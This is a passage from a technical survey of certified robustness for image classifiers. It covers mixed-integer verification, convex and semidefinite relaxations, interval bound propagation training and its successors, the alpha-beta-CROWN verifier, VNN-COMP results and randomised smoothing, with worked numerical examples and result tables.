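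They trained two copies of a network with three layers of 24 neurons, one normally and one adversarially. For each of ten MNIST images and each of its nine wrong labels, they ran the Carlini-Wagner attack and then searched, to within 0.001, for the smallest perturbation that produced that label. This gave 90 searches per network for each norm.

In the ℓ∞ norm, 38 searches finished on the ordinary network and 81 on the adversarially trained one. For the 35 that finished on both, the average smallest perturbation rose from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. On this small network, adversarial training had therefore removed nearby adversarial examples rather than just making them harder for attacks to find.

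The factor is less certain because it comes from only ten images and includes only the searches that were easy enough to finish. Across all 90 searches, the smallest perturbations found before time ran out averaged 0.061 and 0.203, a factor of 3.3. Those averages may overstate the true minimum, especially for the ordinary network, where more searches were unfinished.

The experiment also measured how close the Carlini-Wagner attack came to the smallest possible perturbation. In the ℓ∞ searches that finished, it came within about 12% on average, but in many cases the true minimum was 30% or 40% smaller than the attack's result. In the most extreme cases, the gradient had at first led the attack away from the nearest adversarial example.

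### Mixed-integer programming

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, gave the exact problem to a commercial solver for linear inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. Suppose a neuron's weighted sum z must lie between a negative number l and a positive number u. A variable a, which must be 0 or 1, records whether the neuron is on. Its output h then satisfies

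h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u · a, h ≤ z − l · (1 − a).

If a = 0, the first and third constraints force h to be 0. If a = 1, the second and fourth force h to equal z. A neuron whose l and u have the same sign is always on or always off, so it doesn't need the variable a. The solver has to handle separate cases only for the remaining neurons, which Tjeng and colleagues call unstable.

Tight values of l and u therefore save a lot of time. Tjeng and colleagues first computed rough values with interval arithmetic, then refined them with slower linear programs only where this could help. On an MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs, only about 121 were unstable for a typical image, and a check took 3.5 seconds on average. The average rose to 58 seconds when they computed l and u for all possible images instead of the ball around one image. It was 4,598 seconds when they replaced l and u with a symmetric pair,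 −M and M, as several earlier mixed-integer verifiers had done.

They reported finding the smallest adversarial perturbations on small MNIST networks two to three orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex did. The factor is only approximate because they took Reluplex's times from another group's paper and did not rerun it.

How a network was trained affected the running time more than its size did. The network that took 3.5 seconds had been trained for certification with the method described next. A network of the same shape that had been trained adversarially had about 546 unstable neurons per image and took 136 seconds.

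### The triangle relaxation

Even seconds per image are too slow for training, which needs an answer for every image many times over. A relaxation is faster because it replaces the exact problem with an easier one. If a may be any number between 0 and 1, the constraints above reduce to

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u · (z − l) / (u − l).

On a graph of h against z, these three inequalities enclose a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). The real ReLU follows the two lower sides, and the relaxation allows every point inside as well. PLANET, an exact solver from 2017, had used the same triangle as an intermediate step. Wong and Kolter built a training method on the triangle in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (2017).

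The polytope in their title is the set of all score vectors that the relaxed network can produce, which includes every score vector the real network can produce within the ball. Because all the constraints are linear, a linear program can find the smallest lead of the correct class in this larger set. The image is robust if that lead is positive, but a negative lead is inconclusive because the real network may be unable to produce those scores.

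In the two-neuron example, z₁ = x₁ + x₂ − 1 and z₂ = x₁ − x₂ both lie between −0.2 and 0.2. The upper sides of their triangles are h₁ ≤ (z₁ + 0.2)/2 and h₂ ≤ (z₂ + 0.2)/2. Adding them gives

h₁ + h₂ ≤ (2x₁ − 1 + 0.4)/2 = x₁ − 0.3 ≤ 0.3.

The lead is therefore at least 0.35 − 0.3 = 0.05, which certifies the image, although the true minimum is 0.15. A cruder method that used only the separate limits h₁ ≤ 0.2 and h₂ ≤ 0.2 would give a lower bound of −0.05 and fail, because it ignores that no choice of pixels brings both neurons to 0.2 at once.

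### Training on the dual bound

Solving a linear program for every image and rival class is still too slow for training. But each program has a dual, a second problem in which every permitted solution gives a valid lower bound on the lead. Training can therefore use any reasonable solution of the dual, without solving either problem to optimality.

Wong and Kolter showed that the dual has nearly the same form as backpropagation, the backward pass that computes gradients in ordinary training. The main difference is at the unstable neurons, where Wong and Kolter used a slope of u/(u − l), the slope of the triangle's upper side. Neurons that are always on have slope 1 and neurons that are always off have slope 0.

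In the example, the calculation runs as follows:

1. The lead, 0.35 − h₁ − h₂, has a weight of −1 on each neuron.
2. The slope at both neurons is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5, so the weights on z₁ and z₂ are −0.5.
3. Passing these back to the pixels gives −0.5 − 0.5 = −1 for x₁ and −0.5 + 0.5 = 0 for x₂.
4. The attacker can change each pixel by 0.1, which lowers the lead by at most 0.1 × (1 + 0) = 0.1.
5. Each unstable neuron lowers the bound by another 0.1, the height of its triangle's upper side at z = 0.

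The bound is 0.35 − 0.1 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.05, the same as before. On other networks this shortcut can give a looser bound than the linear program, but the bound is always valid. Every step is differentiable, so training can adjust the weights to improve the bound directly.

Finding l and u takes most of the computation. Wong and Kolter applied the same calculation to every hidden neuron, layer by layer, which takes the equivalent of one pass through the network for each number in the input and one more for each unstable neuron. Training on MNIST took about five hours on one graphics processor, between a hundred and a thousand times the computation of ordinary training. Wong and Kolter considered the direct method completely infeasible for ImageNet.

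Their MNIST network had two convolutional layers and two fully connected ones. With robust training at ℓ∞ radius 0.1, its clean error was 1.80%, its error under PGD 4.11% and its certified error 5.82%. With ordinary training, its clean error was 1.07%, but PGD raised the error to 81.68% and the method could not certify any images. Robust training raised clean error more on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, from 9.36% to 21.73%, and certified error there was 34.53%.

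The bound also provides a way to detect attacks within a given radius. If the network's prediction on an incoming image has a certificate of radius 0.1, the image cannot be a correctly classified one that an attacker changed by 0.1 or less to cause an error. Rejecting every image without such a certificate catches all of these attacks but also rejects some harmless images.

### The semidefinite bound

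Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, trained on a different bound. They had released a first version of their paper shortly before Wong and Kolter's appeared. Their method handles only networks with one hidden layer. Let g be the rival's lead over the correct class, which is negative when the prediction is right. Then

g(x + δ) ≤ g(x) + ε · max ‖∇g‖₁,

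where the maximum is over the ℓ∞ ball and ‖∇g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Each ReLU has a slope of 0 or 1. Raghunathan and colleagues let each slope take any value between 0 and 1, independently of the image and of the other neurons.

Finding the maximum is still hard. The problem resembles MAXCUT, the NP-hard task of dividing a graph's nodes into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between them. Raghunathan and colleagues adapted a well-known approximation for MAXCUT that replaces the products of pairs of unknowns with the entries of a matrix and requires only that the matrix have no negative eigenvalues. This gives a semidefinite program, which standard software can solve, and its answer is never below the true maximum.

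In the two-neuron example, the true maximum of ‖∇g‖₁ is 2, and the semidefinite program gives an upper bound of 1 + √2, or about 2.41. The lead is therefore at least 0.35 − 0.241 = 0.109, a better bound than the triangle's 0.05. On other networks, the triangle can give the tighter bound.

The semidefinite program depends only on the network's weights, so one solution for each pair of classes works for every image. Solving all the programs for a ten-class network took about eight hours, too long to repeat during training. Computing a bound from the dual requires only the largest eigenvalue of a matrix, and the bound is valid for any values of the dual variables, so Raghunathan and colleagues trained those variables together with the weights.

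On MNIST at radius 0.1, their network of 500 hidden neurons had a clean error of 4.2% and a certified error of 35%.

### Why the certificates differed

Most of the difference between 35% and 5.8% comes from the networks' architectures. Wong and Kolter also trained a network with the single hidden layer that Raghunathan and colleagues had used. Its certified error was 26%, and its error under PGD was 22%. The network trained on the semidefinite bound had a higher certified error, 35%, but a lower error under PGD, 15%.

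Neither bound could certify much on a network trained for the other. The linear-programming bound gave a certified error of 99% on the network trained for the semidefinite bound, and the semidefinite bound gave 93% on the network trained for the linear-programming bound. Both networks resisted most PGD attacks, so the high certified errors were mainly due to loose bounds. Training had made each network easy to certify only with the bound used in its training. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang's *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (2018) reduced this dependence with a tighter relaxation for ReLU networks of any depth, which gave meaningful guarantees on three networks trained without it.

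### Exact errors and the first CIFAR-10 results

In a revised version of their paper, Tjeng and colleagues ran their exact verifier on networks from both groups. They also ran it on CIFAR-10 networks from *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (Wong, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018), which extended the convex-polytope method to larger networks. The table gives error rates, with the true robust error lying between the last two columns. These columns differ when the solver ran out of time on some images.

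| Training method | Dataset and ℓ∞ radius | Clean error | Error under PGD | Certified error, earlier bound | Adversarial example found by exact verifier | Certified error, exact verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convex polytope | MNIST, 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 5.82% | 4.38% | 4.38% |
| Semidefinite bound | MNIST, 0.1 | 4.18% | 11.51% | 34.77% | 14.36% | 30.81% |
| Adversarial training | MNIST, 0.1 | 0.96% | 4.10% | none | 4.21% | 7.21% |
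| Convex polytope | MNIST, 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 62.49% | 48.98% | 48.98% |
| Convex polytope | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 39.14% | 48.23% | 53.59% | 49.84% | 50.20% |
| Convex polytope | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 72.93% | 76.52% | 78.52% | 77.29% | 77.60% |

The first row gives the first exact robust error computed for an MNIST classifier at this radius. PGD's estimate was 0.27 percentage points below the exact error, and the certificate's bound was 1.44 points above it. At radius 0.4, however, PGD failed to find existing adversarial examples for almost 10% of the test images.

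For the network trained on the semidefinite bound, the solver ran out of time on 16% of images. Tjeng and colleagues set the smallest 80% of the first layer's weights and the smallest 25% of the second layer's to zero. The clean error barely changed, at 4.22%, but the solver now showed that the robust error was between 15.03% and 18.26%. The original network's true robust error was probably also far below the 35% upper bound from its certificate.

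Under the earlier bound, the two CIFAR-10 networks had certified accuracies of 46.41% at radius 2/255 and 21.48% at 8/255. Exact verification added only 3.4 and 0.9 points respectively, so better proofs could not have raised these accuracies much. The larger network, a residual network with 107,496 ReLUs, was easy to verify because only about 1,900 ReLUs were unstable for a typical image, but it misclassified nearly three quarters of the unmodified images.

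## Training on interval bounds, 2018 to 2026

Training with Wong and Kolter's bound took hours on MNIST and was far too slow for ImageNet. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018), Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues trained with a much cruder bound that takes little more computation than running the network. In most of their tests, the cruder bound also gave higher certified accuracy. Leading methods for training ReLU networks with ℓ∞ certificates still build on this bound.

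### Passing a box through the network

Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes a lower and an upper limit for every neuron, one layer at a time. Together, the limits for one layer form a box with a centre μ and a radius r for each neuron. If the next layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W and adds a vector b, the new box has

μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W| r,

where |W| is W with its minus signs removed. The new limits are μ′ − r′ and μ′ + r′. A ReLU never falls when its input rises, so applying it to both limits gives the limits of its output.

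The two-pixel image from the previous section illustrates the calculation. Both pixels are 0.5, and the attacker may change each by up to 0.1. The neurons compute h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), and the correct class leads by 0.35 − h₁ − h₂.

1. The pixels have centre 0.5 and radius 0.1.
2. Both weighted sums have centre 0 and radius 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, so they lie between −0.2 and 0.2.
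3. The ReLUs turn these limits into 0 and 0.2, a box with centre 0.1 and radius 0.1.
4. The lead has centre 0.35 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.15 and radius 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, so its lower limit is −0.05.

IBP therefore fails on an image that the triangle relaxation certifies. The error arises in step 4, which treats the two neurons as independent.

Such errors multiply with depth. Suppose a layer turns (x₁, x₂) into (x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂). Applying it twice gives (2x₁, 2x₂), so the true radius doubles, but IBP's radius quadruples. After twenty such layers, IBP overstates the radius by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

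The error disappears when one choice of pixels gives every neuron its worst value. If both neurons in the example computed x₁ + x₂ − 1, the interval bound on the lead would be exact. Training can therefore tighten the bounds by changing the weights, but this limits what the network can compute.

### Crude bounds beat tighter ones

To train on the box, Gowal and colleagues built a list of worst-case scores, with the correct class at its lower limit and every other class at its upper limit. The training loss was

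κ · loss(clean scores) + (1 − κ) · loss(worst-case scores).

Training began with κ = 1 and ε = 0, which is ordinary training, then gradually lowered κ, typically to 1/2, and raised ε to the target radius. Gowal and colleagues found the slow increase in ε necessary. They often trained at a larger radius than they tested at, for example 0.2 instead of 0.1 on MNIST. They also bounded each difference between two class scores directly from the last hidden layer, because bounding the scores separately and then subtracting ignores that both depend on the same neurons.

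Gowal and colleagues certified their trained networks with Tjeng and colleagues' mixed-integer method, allowing ten minutes per image. The best certified accuracy for a single network rose from 80.68% to 91.95% on MNIST at radius 0.3 and from 21.78% to 32.04% on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255.

With interval bounds, one pass over the MNIST training set took 3.5 seconds for a small network. Ordinary training took 1.5 seconds, adversarial training with seven-step PGD took 8.5 seconds, and a faster version of Wong and Kolter's method took two minutes. This speed allowed Gowal and colleagues to train a network with 230,000 hidden neurons, which was too large for the slower method. They also certified 6.13% of images at radius 1/255 on a version of ImageNet reduced to 64 × 64 pixels. This figure is low, though well above the 0.1% that a constant classifier would reach on the 1,000 classes.

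Training with IBP produced networks on which IBP could certify almost as many images as a mixed-integer solver. On MNIST at radius 0.3, IBP alone certified 91.79% of images, 0.16 percentage points less than the solver. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the difference was 0.48 points.

Part of IBP's advantage came from its speed, which left time to train larger networks and search more thoroughly for good training settings. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, however, Wong and Kolter's approach gave better results, and the mixed-integer solver certified 5.9 points more than IBP alone.

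### Why tighter bounds can train worse

Tighter bounds always help to verify a finished network, but the common relaxations have a limit. The triangle is the smallest convex set containing a single ReLU's possible inputs and outputs, so a method that relaxes each neuron separately cannot prove a lead above 0.05 in the two-pixel example, although the true minimum is 0.15. Salman, Yang and colleagues called this limit the convex relaxation barrier in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019). They computed the best bounds such relaxations allow and found them not much better than those of faster, approximate methods.

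The barrier explains why tighter relaxations help less than one might hope, but not why they give worse results than intervals in training. According to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Jovanović and colleagues traced the worse results to optimisation: tighter relaxations can make the training loss discontinuous and harder to minimise.

CROWN, a widely used linear bound, encloses each unstable ReLU between two straight lines. The lower line is either h = 0 or h = z, whichever leaves the smaller area between the lines. If a neuron's input lies between −0.2 and 0.19, CROWN uses h = 0. If training raises the upper limit to 0.21, CROWN switches to h = z, and the bound on the network's output can jump. The gradient before the switch does not reflect this jump. IBP's limits change continuously with the weights because they involve only sums, absolute values and ReLUs.

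Mao and colleagues found that training with IBP, unlike training without it, improves "propagation tightness", which is roughly how closely the computed box fits the real range of outputs. They also found that constraining the network too strongly worsens the trade-off between clean and certified accuracy.

These two explanations are compatible, and neither implies that intervals are the best bound in principle. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) cites work showing that networks trained with tighter relaxations can represent more functions, and also cites attempts to make such training easier by smoothing the loss.

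CROWN-IBP (2020) is a compromise that uses intervals for the hidden layers and CROWN for the final output, then moves gradually to pure IBP during training. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) tuned the mixture automatically on CIFAR-10. At radius 2/255, the best certified accuracy came from keeping a larger share of the CROWN bound to the end of training, while at 8/255 it came from reducing that share almost to zero. This fits the 2018 result that the tighter method did better only at the small radius.

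A 2021 method shortened the IBP training schedule, which had originally raised ε over hundreds of passes through the training data. It chose starting weights that keep the boxes from growing rapidly through the layers, added a penalty that stabilises early training, and normalised the inputs to each ReLU.

### Adding attacks to the training loss

Pure IBP training makes networks easy to certify but lowers their clean accuracy, because it penalises a network for worst cases that no input can produce. Adversarial training preserves more clean accuracy but produces networks that are hard to certify. The most successful methods since 2023 combine the two.

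**SABR** (2023) computes intervals on a small box instead of the whole ball. It runs PGD, centres a box of radius λε on the point PGD finds, with λ between 0 and 1, and moves the box if needed to fit inside the ball. In the two-pixel example, suppose PGD ends at (0.6, 0.6) and λ is 0.4. The box has radius 0.04 and, after the move, centre (0.56, 0.56), so each pixel lies between 0.52 and 0.6. IBP then gives upper bounds of 0.2 on h₁ and 0.08 on h₂, and a lower bound of 0.07 on the lead. On the full ball, the lower bound on the lead was −0.05.

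**TAPS** (2023) passes the full ball through the network's early layers with IBP, then uses PGD to search the resulting box of hidden values for the point that most increases the loss in the later layers. Because IBP overestimates the worst-case loss and PGD underestimates it, their errors partly cancel. A variant, STAPS, starts from SABR's small box instead of the full ball.

**MTL-IBP** (2024) is simpler. It adds the loss on an attacked image to the IBP loss:

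(1 − α) · loss under attack + α · IBP loss.

A related method, **CC-IBP**, applies the same weights to the leads before computing the loss. De Palma and colleagues, who proposed both methods, call a loss "expressive" if it rises continuously from the adversarial loss at α = 0 to the IBP loss at α = 1. SABR also meets this definition. The best α can be very small. In a test of AD-CERT, a later method described below, lowering the IBP weight from 0.05 to 0.0005 on TinyImageNet raised clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. Certified accuracy rose at first, then dropped sharply.

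These training losses are deliberately unsound. SABR's lower limit of 0.07 applies only to the small box and proves nothing about the rest of the ball. CC-IBP can even overestimate the minimum lead. If a weak attack on the two-pixel image stops at (0.55, 0.55), where the lead is 0.25, then α = 0.1 gives

0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × (−0.05) = 0.22,

although the true minimum is 0.15.

A separate verifier produces the final certificate, so misleading values used in training reduce the number of images certified but do not make any certificate false. Ordinary training also minimises a loss that gives no guarantee of robustness.

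On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, MTL-IBP does depend more on complete verification than IBP did. The original MTL-IBP network had a certified accuracy of 51.35% with fast, incomplete bounds and 63.24% with complete verification, according to figures that Kaulen and colleagues collected. The 2018 IBP network gained only half as much from complete verification. At 8/255, the two figures for MTL-IBP were 34.64% and 35.44%, so complete verification made little difference.

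### Learning from a robust teacher

Two methods from 2026 train a student network on the outputs of a teacher, a network with the same architecture that has already been adversarially trained. The student also has an interval bound propagation (IBP) loss, which keeps it verifiable.

**CC-DIST**, published in February, trains the student to match the teacher's features, the values that enter the last layer. Its loss is the CC-IBP loss plus a penalty on the squared distance between the teacher's features on the clean image and the student's features under perturbation. The latter are a mixture of the student's features on an attacked image and their IBP bounds, with the same α as in the CC-IBP loss.

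De Palma trained six networks with each method on each benchmark. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CC-DIST raised average certified accuracy from 63.51% to 64.43% and clean accuracy from 79.83% to 81.59%. On ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, it raised certified accuracy from 13.56% to 14.12%, more than twice the 2018 figure. The 95% confidence intervals did not overlap in either case. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it raised clean accuracy by about one point, but the change in certified accuracy, from 34.89% to 35.05%, was well within the uncertainty.

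**AD-CERT**, published in June, copies the teacher's probabilities instead:

(1 − α) · KL(teacher on clean image ‖ student on attacked image) + α · IBP loss.

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, and is zero when they agree. If the teacher gives "cat" a probability of 0.7 and "dog" 0.1, the student should score "cat" higher than "dog" by log(0.7/0.1), or about 1.95. Ordinary adversarial training has no target for this gap, because its loss keeps falling as the correct class's score moves further above the others. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* suggests that the finite target makes the loss smoother.

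The same paper compares the two methods using a shared teacher and verifier. AD-CERT had the higher certified accuracy on all three benchmarks, by 5.40 points on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, while CC-DIST had the higher clean accuracy. The certified gap probably overstates AD-CERT's advantage, because the comparison used settings chosen for AD-CERT. CC-DIST's certified accuracy at 2/255 was 59.80% in this comparison, but averaged 64.43% in De Palma's own runs. Against that average, AD-CERT's lead is less than one point.

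### How α,β-CROWN proves robustness

The certified figures for AD-CERT and for the networks of Kaulen and colleagues come from α,β-CROWN. This complete verifier combines linear bounds with branch and bound, which divides a hard problem into easier cases.

For each unstable neuron with input limits l < 0 < u, the verifier encloses the ReLU between two lines:

αz ≤ h ≤ u · (z − l) / (u − l).

The verifier works backwards from the lead, replacing each neuron with the line that gives the lower result, until only a linear function of the pixels remains. The minimum of that function over an ℓ∞ ball is easy to compute. The bound is valid for every α between 0 and 1, so the verifier uses gradient ascent to find values of α that raise it. Wong and Kolter's calculation is the special case α = u/(u − l).

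If the bound is still negative, the verifier splits the problem into two branches, one with an unstable neuron on and the other with it off. In the branch where the neuron is on (z ≥ 0), subtracting βz from the lead never raises it, for any β ≥ 0. The minimum of the reduced lead is therefore a valid lower bound for that branch, and gradient ascent can adjust β as well. The image is robust if every branch ends with a positive bound.

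For an example, lower the clean lead in the two-pixel network from 0.35 to 0.28. The true minimum is then 0.08, but the triangle gives −0.02, so the verifier has to split:

- If the first neuron is off, h₂ is at most 0.2 and the lead is at least 0.08.
- If the first neuron is on, the bound is still −0.02, so the verifier splits on the second neuron.
- With the first neuron on and the second off, h₁ is at most 0.2 and the lead is at least 0.08.
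- With both on, h₁ + h₂ = 2x₁ − 1, which is at most 0.2, and the lead is again at least 0.08.

Three branches are enough to prove a result that no relaxation of single neurons could prove. The number of branches can grow exponentially on a large network, so α,β-CROWN processes many at once on a graphics processor. It also adds cutting planes, which are extra inequalities that can link several neurons and rule out combinations that the separate relaxations allow. For small networks, it can instead pass its bounds to a mixed-integer solver.

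### The verification competition

Researchers have compared verifiers every year since 2020 in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, VNN-COMP. The organisers run all the tools on rented computers of equal cost. A tool earns 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample, loses 150 for a wrong answer, and gets nothing if it runs out of time. Each benchmark has the same weight, and the best tool on each scores 100.

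Eight teams took part in the sixth competition, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The seventh, in July 2026, ranked thirteen tools. Its main track had 24 benchmarks and 3,373 problems, including aircraft collision avoidance, power grids, malware detection and image classification. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report these results for the leading tools:

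| Tool | Score | Properties proved | Counterexamples found |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 |

α,β-CROWN solved 94% of the problems. Vibecheck, in second place, was new. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University made it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It combines known techniques such as linear bounds and mixed-integer programming with its own branch-and-bound solver. Several tools gave wrong answers or failed to supply a valid counterexample, and verifier bugs are a subject of their own.

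The organisers need problems that tools can attempt within a time limit, so high scores do not mean that verification is easy in general. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that runs PGD and then CROWN bounds without any branching, solved 1,551 problems, or 46%. One benchmark at the harder end consists of networks trained with MTL-IBP and includes problems that α,β-CROWN had failed to solve in 1,000 seconds. Konstantin Kaulen, who proposed it, had first run α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six networks, and 2,994 of the 60,000 checks ran out of time.

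### Certified accuracy from 2018 to 2026

The table gives certified accuracy, with clean accuracy in brackets. The first seven rows follow the comparison published with AD-CERT, except for CROWN-IBP, whose figures come from Kaulen and colleagues. The results in the rows from IBP to MTL-IBP come from *CTBENCH*, for which Mao and colleagues retuned the older methods, so these results are higher than many of the original figures. The last two rows show MTL-IBP after further tuning in 2026.

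| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP (2018) | 55.99% (67.49%) | 35.28% (48.51%) | 19.82% (26.77%) |
| CROWN-IBP (2020) | 57.11% (67.60%) | 32.59% (48.25%) | 22.14% (28.44%) |
| SABR (2023) | 63.61% (77.86%) | 35.34% (52.71%) | 20.96% (30.58%) |
| TAPS or STAPS (2023) | 64.21% (77.05%) | 35.25% (49.96%) | 22.31% (30.63%) |
| MTL-IBP (2024) | 64.41% (78.82%) | 35.41% (54.28%) | 27.73% (35.97%) |
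| CC-DIST (2026) | 64.60% (81.55%) | 35.52% (55.13%) | 27.88% (43.78%) |
| AD-CERT (2026) | 65.08% (79.21%) | 35.84% (53.69%) | 28.19% (40.06%) |
| MTL-IBP, Kaulen and colleagues | 64.54% (79.87%) | 35.27% (54.18%) | 30.67% (39.75%) |
| MTL-IBP, Ladner and colleagues | 66.04% (83.54%) | 35.49% (57.19%) | 27.81% (41.21%) |

On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, certified accuracy rose by about ten points and clean accuracy by sixteen from IBP to the best network of 2026. On TinyImageNet, certified accuracy rose from 19.82% to 30.67%. MNIST had little room for improvement. AD-CERT reached a certified accuracy of 98.53% at radius 0.1 and 93.98% at radius 0.3, compared with 98.26% and 93.80% for IBP.

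At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, AD-CERT's certified accuracy is only 0.56 points higher than IBP's, about the same size as the uncertainty in De Palma's average for CC-DIST at this radius (0.50 points either way over six runs). Clean accuracy did improve, from 48.51% to as much as 57.19%, so the newer networks classify more unmodified images correctly without being certifiably robust on more of them.

The same pattern holds when the older methods are carefully tuned. Kaulen and colleagues tuned IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP with the same automatic search, using 300 training runs per method on each benchmark. For each method, they looked for all the best trade-offs between clean and certified accuracy rather than a single network. CROWN-IBP improved to 60.94% at 2/255, nearly four points above its result in the table. At 8/255, IBP reached 35.35% and MTL-IBP 35.27%. At the smaller radii, the newer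 methods still led IBP by more than eight points, so better tuning alone does not explain their progress there.

The figures are probably somewhat too high for all the methods, because researchers commonly choose training settings by their results on the test images. When Kaulen and colleagues instead chose settings on images held out from the CIFAR-10 training set, the results were worse for every method at 2/255 and almost always at 8/255. They held out a fifth of the training set, so training on fewer images may explain part of the drop.

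Better verifiers could raise certified accuracy at 2/255 but would barely raise it at 8/255. In tests by Ladner and colleagues, the verifier left 6.58% of images undecided for the network in the table at 2/255 and 1.34% at 8/255. Even if all the undecided images at 8/255 were robust, certified accuracy would reach only 36.83%. A wider network at 2/255 had higher clean accuracy, 85.37%, but lower certified accuracy, 60.28%, with 14.33% of images undecided. It may be more robust than the standard network, but nobody has proved this within the time limit.

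Longer time limits for verification help less than one might expect. Kaulen and colleagues spent 1,311 hours verifying their MTL-IBP networks at 2/255 with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. With a limit of 100 seconds, verification took 208 hours and the same networks came out as the best compromises. The researchers recommend training networks that are quick to verify instead of spending more time on the last few images.

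De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have a fundamental limitation at a perturbation radius of 8/255. SortNet, a network with a different architecture and a Lipschitz constant of one, had already reached a certified accuracy of 40.39% at that radius in 2022.

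## Randomised smoothing, 2018 to 2026

Randomised smoothing, which classifies an image by majority vote over noisy copies of it, certified full-size ImageNet pictures in 2018. Interval-based training reached ImageNet later, and only on pictures of reduced size. Smoothing could handle the full-size pictures because it uses only the network's predictions and requires no analysis of its internals. A small change to the image barely changes the distribution of noisy copies, so it can barely change the vote. The guarantee applies to the whole voting procedure, called the smoothed classifier, but the network inside it, the base classifier, remains as easy to fool as before.

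### The argument from differential privacy

Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, took their proof from a theory about protecting people's records in databases. A randomised computation is differentially private if changing one record barely changes the probability of any result. Lecuyer and colleagues treated the image as the database and its pixels as the records. A noisy network A is private with parameters ρ and τ if, for any two images x and x′ within a chosen distance L and any set S of outputs,

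P(A(x) ∈ S) ≤ e^ρ · P(A(x′) ∈ S) + τ.

They proved that the network's average class scores obey the same inequality. Apart from the small terms in τ, an attacker can therefore at most divide the top class's average score by e^ρ and multiply a rival's by e^ρ. The prediction cannot change if

top score > e^(2ρ) · runner-up's score + (1 + e^ρ) · τ.

Suppose τ = 0 and ρ = 0.5, so that e^ρ is 1.65. If "cat" averages 0.7 and "dog" 0.2, an attacker can at most lower "cat" to 0.42 and raise "dog" to 0.33, so "cat" still scores higher. To protect against ℓ2 changes of size L, the noise must have a standard deviation of √(2 ln(1.25/τ)) · L/ρ, so a larger radius requires more noise.

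Any computation on the output of a private computation is also private, so Lecuyer and colleagues could leave the structure of an existing classifier unchanged. They took Inception-v3, an ordinary ImageNet network, and put a small autoencoder (a network trained to reproduce its input) in front of it, adding the noise after the autoencoder's first layer. They kept that layer from increasing the distances between inputs, because training would otherwise have made its outputs ever larger until the noise had little effect.

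One of these networks had a certified accuracy of 59% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.09, and another with more noise had 40% at 0.2. These were the first certified results for a network of this size on ImageNet. Each certificate typically took about 300 noisy runs of the network.

### The largest radius the votes can justify

The privacy bound is valid but loose. Cohen and colleagues found the best possible one for Gaussian noise. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise on each number in the image, pA the probability that the base classifier gives the most common answer on a noisy copy, and pB the probability of the second most common answer. The smoothed classifier's prediction cannot change within an ℓ2 radius of

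R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, Φ⁻¹(pA) is 2.326 and Φ⁻¹(pB) is −2.326, so R = 0.25 × 4.652, or about 1.16. With the same votes as scores, the privacy formula gives at most 0.28. The radius shrinks quickly as the vote becomes closer. With σ still 0.5 and pB = 1 − pA, R is 0.64 for a vote share of 90% and 0.13 for one of 60%.

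The proof is easiest to follow with two classes. Suppose "cat" wins a share pA of the noisy copies of the image x, and an attacker moves x by δ. The proof uses the worst case, which is the base classifier that loses the most "cat" votes after the move, among all those with this vote share at x.

1. Moving the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies. Points far along the direction of δ become more likely, and points in the opposite direction become less likely.
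2. The worst classifier therefore answers "cat" only at the points whose probability falls the most. These points fill a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ.
3. For this half-space to contain a share pA of the original cloud, its boundary must lie at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(pA) from x.
4. After the move, the centre of the cloud is closer to the boundary by ‖δ‖₂, and the share of "cat" votes is Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖₂/σ).
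5. This share stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖₂ < σΦ⁻¹(pA), which equals R when pB = 1 − pA.

The base classifier could be the half-space, in which case the smoothed prediction changes just beyond R, so no proof that uses only the vote shares can give a larger radius.

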